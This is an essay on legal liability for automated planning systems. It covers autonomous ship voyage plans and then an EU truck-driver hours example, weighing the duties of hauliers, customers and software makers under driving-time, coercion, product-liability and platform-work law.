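The master should verify that a voyage plan is correct and approve it before an autonomous navigation system can use it, and do the same for any change. A system that develops its own plan should have access to all the nautical data it needs and present the plan in a form that lets the master approve it. During the voyage, the system should keep within set limits on either side of the route and alert the master if conditions call for a deviation. People should be able to override the system immediately, by means independent of it.

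The master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, but may work from a control centre on land if nobody is on board. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in the draft text and questions whether any function can be fully autonomous if the code also requires human oversight and control.

The master's approval could be useful in deciding liability because it connects each plan to a person. If a master carelessly approves a dangerous plan before departure, the reasoning in the Libra case applies much as it would to a paper plan. If the master carelessly approves a change at sea, the owner can normally rely on the exception for navigational errors.

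The outcome is less clear if the system changes the route on its own and runs the ship aground. The exception covers errors by the master, crew, pilot or other "servants of the carrier", and a court might not count a computer program among them. The owner could try the general exception for causes that involve no fault by the carrier or its staff, but would then have to prove that nobody had been careless in setting up, updating or supervising the system.

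## Who answers for an infeasible plan: operators, customers and software makers on land

At sea, the shipowner usually answers for a dangerous plan that the crew made before departure. On land, an unlawful route can involve a haulage firm, its customer, the driver and the maker of the planning software, each subject to different laws.

Suppose a truck driver in the European Union drives 56 hours in one week. The fortnightly limit of 90 hours leaves him 34 for the next. His firm's planning software treats each day separately and gives him five routes of nine hours each. Each route is legal on its own, but together they exceed his remaining hours by 11. He reaches the limit seven hours into Thursday's route, finishes it anyway and sets out again on Friday. Seven hours into that route, nine hours over the limit, he runs into the back of a car and injures the woman driving it.

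### The haulage firm

Under Article 10 of the European Union's driving-time Regulation, a haulage firm must organize the work so that its drivers "are able to comply" with the limits. It must also instruct them properly and make regular checks. The firm in the example planned a week that the driver could not legally complete, and checking his tachograph data on Monday morning would have revealed the problem. The Regulation has no exception for firms that relied on software.

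The firm is also liable for infringements that its drivers commit, even abroad. Countries may limit this liability to firms that have broken their own duties, as Britain does in its version of the law. They may also consider evidence that a firm can't reasonably be held responsible, for example that it planned a 34-hour week and the driver secretly worked for a second company. Such evidence would not help a firm that sent out the 45-hour plan itself.

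Each country sets its own penalties, which can fall on the firm or the driver. If an infringement clearly endangers road safety, the authorities can hold the truck until the problem is fixed, and can suspend the firm's licence. In the IndiGo case, the regulator likewise fined the airline and disciplined its managers, although the investigating committee had also blamed deficient software support.

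Article 10 also bans bonuses for distance or the amount of goods carried if they endanger road safety or encourage drivers to break the limits. A firm could break this rule by basing each driver's bonus on the planner's record of tonnes delivered.

### The customer

The same article applies to companies that have no trucks. Consignors (the companies that send the goods), freight forwarders, main contractors and driver agencies must ensure that "contractually agreed transport time schedules respect this Regulation". Countries must have penalties for these companies too.

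For example, a contract might give a haulier eight hours to carry goods 600 kilometres. At 80 kilometres an hour, the driving takes seven and a half hours, and the compulsory break brings the total to eight and a quarter. No driver working alone can legally meet that schedule, and the customer could have worked this out before signing. The customer in the crash example is in a better position because a driver with enough hours left could have delivered its goods on Friday afternoon as it wanted, and the firm chose the driver.

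Responsibility is less clear when a customer's booking system moves a delivery slot forward while the truck is on the road. A court would have to decide whether the new time is part of the agreed schedule.

Companies that supply planning software are not on the list. If the police had stopped the driver on Friday morning, the firm might have had to pay a fine, but the Regulation would have imposed no penalty on the company whose software planned the week.

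### The American rule on coercion

American limits also apply to hours totalled over several days, so a planner that treats each day separately can make the same mistake there. The hours-of-service rules forbid a carrier to require or permit driving beyond the limits. FMCSA's *Prohibiting Coercion of Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2015) introduced a separate rule that also covers shippers, receivers and brokers, who "may not coerce a driver of a commercial motor vehicle" to break safety regulations (quoted from CustomsMobile's *§ 390.6*).

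Whether an act counts as coercion depends partly on what the driver says. According to *Between Care and Coercion* (2015), a commentary by the law firm McGuireWoods, the draft rule seemed to oblige customers and brokers to ask whether each request would force a driver to break a regulation. The final rule instead requires the driver to state that it would, and to identify the regulation "at least generally". It is coercion only if the company then withholds work or threatens to. In a US Department of Transportation statement, the acting head of FMCSA described the rule more broadly, saying that it was coercion to demand a schedule that the driver says is impossible within the legal hours.

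On either description, the driver has to object before anyone can be said to have coerced him. If he accepts a route that software sends to his phone without comment, nobody has coerced him. An app with only "accept" and "decline" buttons makes it harder to object, because he has nowhere to say which rule the route would break.

Ranking software can also penalize drivers for refusing a route without anyone deciding that it should. If it offers the best loads to drivers who accept the most routes, a driver who declines because he is out of hours would get worse work afterwards. He could argue that the carrier was withholding work because of a lawful refusal. But a complaint to FMCSA has to explain how the coercion occurred, and he probably wouldn't know how the ranking works. A carrier can avoid this problem by adding a third button for routes the driver considers illegal. Pressing it would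 block the route until a dispatcher had checked the driver's hours, and would not affect his ranking.

### Australia's chain of responsibility

Under the Australian duty described in *Heavy Vehicle ‘Unfit to Drive’ Laws to Commence August 2026*, nobody may tell or ask a tired driver to take a truck out, openly or indirectly, whether or not the driver objects. Amendments that took effect on 1 August 2026 extend the duty to drivers who are unfit for other reasons, and to vehicles from 4.5 tonnes instead of 12. The National Heavy Vehicle Regulator's notice *A new era of regulation* (2026) calls the amendments the most significant overhaul since the law began in 2012. A route that a firm's software sends automatically could well count as an indirect request.

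The law also makes each party in the "chain of responsibility" answer for the safety of its own part of the transport. *HVNL 2026 CoR Changes*, by the compliance-training company MAEZ, lists consignors and schedulers among these parties, alongside operators. The regulator's new code of practice, described in Owner Driver's *NHVR unveils updated Master Code*, is meant to help all of them meet this duty. According to MAEZ, the most serious category of offence covers breaches that expose someone to a risk of death or serious injury.

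Under such a law, the person who drew up the 45-hour week could be held directly responsible for it. She could not defend herself by saying that the driver had never complained, or that each day's route had passed the software's check.

It is harder to say whether a software company can be a scheduler. A company that only sells a program probably isn't one, because the haulier decides what to do with the plans. A company that runs the planning itself and sends routes straight to drivers comes much closer to being one.

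### What a software maker promises

Software makers can leave legal compliance to their customers, as Timefold does with its planner, which assigns visits to technicians and plans their routes. The planner is a conventional optimizer, not a learned one. In its documentation page *Configuring labor law compliance*, the company writes that it "does not provide legal advice or guarantee compliance" and that users have to check the results themselves.

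The software can limit travel time within a shift and schedule breaks. If a visit would take a driver over the travel limit, the software leaves it unassigned. It does not enforce rules that span several shifts, such as daily rest and the 56-hour and 90-hour driving limits, so customers have to record those hours elsewhere and adjust each driver's limits before every planning run. The company advises them not to rely on the default settings, to test changes on small data sets and to keep records of their configuration for audits.

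If the haulier in the example used software like this and forgot to adjust the limits, Friday's route came from a wrong input, which gave the driver nine available hours when there were none. The software worked as documented and still planned an illegal week. It could instead be designed not to plan for a driver whose recent hours are missing. That would annoy customers who keep those records elsewhere, but it would have stopped the 45-hour week before Monday.

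### Suing the maker in the European Union

Unlike the haulier, the injured woman never accepted the software's terms. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), no contract can limit her claim against the maker. She has to prove that a defective product caused her damage, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive explicitly counts software as a product. This includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, according to Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December. Software already on sale stays under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those cover software at all.

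The directive allows only people to claim, not companies, and excludes damage to property used exclusively for work. The woman can therefore claim for her injuries and her private car, but the haulier can't claim for its truck. The truck driver could claim for his injuries, although a court might award him less because he knowingly drove past the limit. An insurer that has paid the woman may be able to take over her claim, depending on national law. Insurers have the money and expertise for such cases, so they may bring some of the first lawsuits against makers of planning software.

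The software maker can't reduce what it owes a crash victim by pointing to the haulier's mistakes. If her losses come to 400,000 euros and both the software and the haulier contributed to the crash, she can claim the full amount from the maker. The maker can then try to recover a share from the haulier under national law, but if the haulier is bankrupt, the maker bears the whole loss.

#### When a planner is defective

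A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after it is sold.

A warning in the documentation therefore helps the maker but is not decisive. A court could find that a planner with clear instructions was safe, or that the maker should have expected busy dispatchers to skip a manual step before every run. The maker's advertising matters too. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider its failure to do so. So a program sold as a checker for legal driving hours would have to meet a higher standard than one sold only to shorten routes.

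A planner should not be considered defective just because it returns no feasible plan, since the firm can then turn to its fallback. The danger is a planner that presents an illegal plan as finished.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

The woman has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although she has never seen the software. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the maker must disclose the relevant evidence it has. Courts can order the maker to present this evidence in an understandable form and can protect trade secrets. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), companies may have to compile and classify the material instead of just handing over documents.

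Courts also have to presume some facts unless the maker disproves them:

- The product was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- A defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- Either or both are true if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

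In the example, the weak point is the causal link between the illegal plan and the crash. The driver had kept to nine hours a day and could have slept well on Thursday night. The maker would argue that he crashed because he looked at his phone, not because he had driven 99 hours in two weeks. Fatigue would be a plausible explanation if the truck hit the car without braking, but if a tyre burst, the illegal plan would probably not matter, just as the poor voyage plan did not cause the grounding of the Happy Aras.

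#### What the logs are worth

Records of each planning run could decide such a case. The table shows how different records from the example would probably affect it.

| What the records show | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The planner warned that the driver had too few hours, and a dispatcher overrode the warning | Strong evidence for the maker and against the haulier |
| The haulier never entered the previous week's hours | Helps the maker, but raises the question of why the software planned without them |
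| The haulier entered the hours, and the planner ignored them | Strong evidence of a defect |
| The planner had the fortnightly check until an update removed it | Strong evidence of a defect, and the maker can't argue that it arose after the sale |
| There are no records | The maker has little with which to disprove a presumption |

The second row shows why a log should record what data was missing as well as the data itself. A learned planner's log should also record the model version and any random settings, because without them an expert who repeats the request might get a different route. The record of an override should include who made it and why, or it shows only that an override happened.

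However, the haulier could lawfully delete the data that show the 99 hours long before the woman's time to sue runs out. The driving-time Regulation requires firms to keep tachograph data for at least 12 months, and she has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Both companies would be wise to keep their planning records for longer than the Regulation requires and to secure them immediately after an accident.

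#### Updates and unknown defects

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence does not apply to defects caused by software updates within the manufacturer's control, or by the lack of updates needed for safety. The exception could matter when the law changes, as it did in July 2026, when European driving limits were extended to some vans. If a manufacturer supplies updates but never adds the new rule, and a van driver crashes after an illegally long day, a court might treat the missing update as a defect.

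Makers can also argue that, given the state of scientific knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect. A maker of neural planners might say that no one can predict every failure of a network. Even if that is true, the argument is weak when a plan contains too many driving hours and the maker could have included a checker that adds them up. Countries may exclude this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so.

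#### Planners that a firm builds for itself

The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A haulier that has a language model write a planner and uses it to send out its trucks could therefore be the planner's manufacturer. If the model leaves out the fortnightly limit, the firm may face a product liability claim in addition to its ordinary liability as a haulier.

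A firm can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying software it bought. Replacing the code that enforces driver breaks might count if the change increased the risk and the original maker had not foreseen it, but entering shift lengths as the manual describes would be unlikely to count. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

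#### National laws

A directive binds governments, so an injured person generally has to rely on a national law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had adopted such a law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 that had drafts and seven that had taken first steps. It found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

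The national laws may also differ. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than the directive on when proof is too difficult, which would make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions. Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. Courts will also have to decide when a software error is grounds for a claim.

### Riders who work for platforms

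Bicycle couriers fall outside the driving-time Regulation. If a delivery app's deadlines lead a rider to run a red light and crash, the Platform Work Directive of 2024 is more relevant. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), it requires platforms to inform workers about automated systems, offer human review of significant decisions and let workers contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Platforms also may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health, but this protection covers only riders who count as employees.

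Human review comes too late to change a 25-minute deadline, but it can help a rider who later loses work over a late delivery. The right to information may do more for safety, because a union that knows how a platform calculates its deadlines could compare them with the time a legal trip takes, as described for China.

Most countries are late here too. National laws were due by 2 December 2026. The day before, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted them (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). About half of the others were debating bills. Four countries met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is among the countries tagged in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók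 védelmét*. Unions warn that some of the remaining countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

The EU's AI Act may add duties for companies that make or use automated planners, but its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply only to uses classed as high-risk. Lawmakers have also delayed a core part of the act, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The act does not compensate victims, but it could help them in court because a planner that breaks a mandatory safety requirement may be presumed defective. A conventional optimizer with handwritten rules may not count as AI under the act, even though it can produce the same illegal weekly schedule as a learned planner.

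### Should makers carry more of the burden?

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to a system.

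The case for holding makers of planning software liable rests largely on who can prevent errors at the lowest cost. If 500 hauliers each have to configure the fortnightly limit, and each has a 2 per cent chance of getting it wrong, an average of ten firms will send out illegal plans. If a maker writes the rule once with the same 2 per cent risk, the average is the same, because an error would affect all 500 firms. But a maker can afford more careful tests than a haulier with six trucks, and a complaint from any one customer would let it correct the rule for everyone. Liability would give the maker a reason to test carefully and to correct errors.

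The case against making software makers answer for illegal plans is that they lack much of the information. A maker can't know that a driver also works for another firm, that a collective agreement sets a shorter day or that a dispatcher typed in the wrong hours. Timefold points out that labour laws vary even between localities. If makers had to answer for every illegal plan, some might drop the settings that let a firm add its own rules, or stop selling to small hauliers. A haulier that expected the maker to pay might also check its plans less carefully, although the haulier is the one that can tell a tired driver to stop.

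These objections are reasonable for facts that only the haulier knows, but weaker for published rules such as the 90-hour limit. It would be reasonable to require a maker that advertises its software for trucks to include those rules, and to make the software block a plan when the driver's recent hours are missing. The haulier would remain responsible for entering the right hours and for any decision to override the block. The EU directive might divide responsibility in much the same way if courts treat software that plans without those hours as unsafe. But it applies only after someone has been hurt or has lost property or data, so the maker would have owed nothing under it if the driver had got home safely on Friday.
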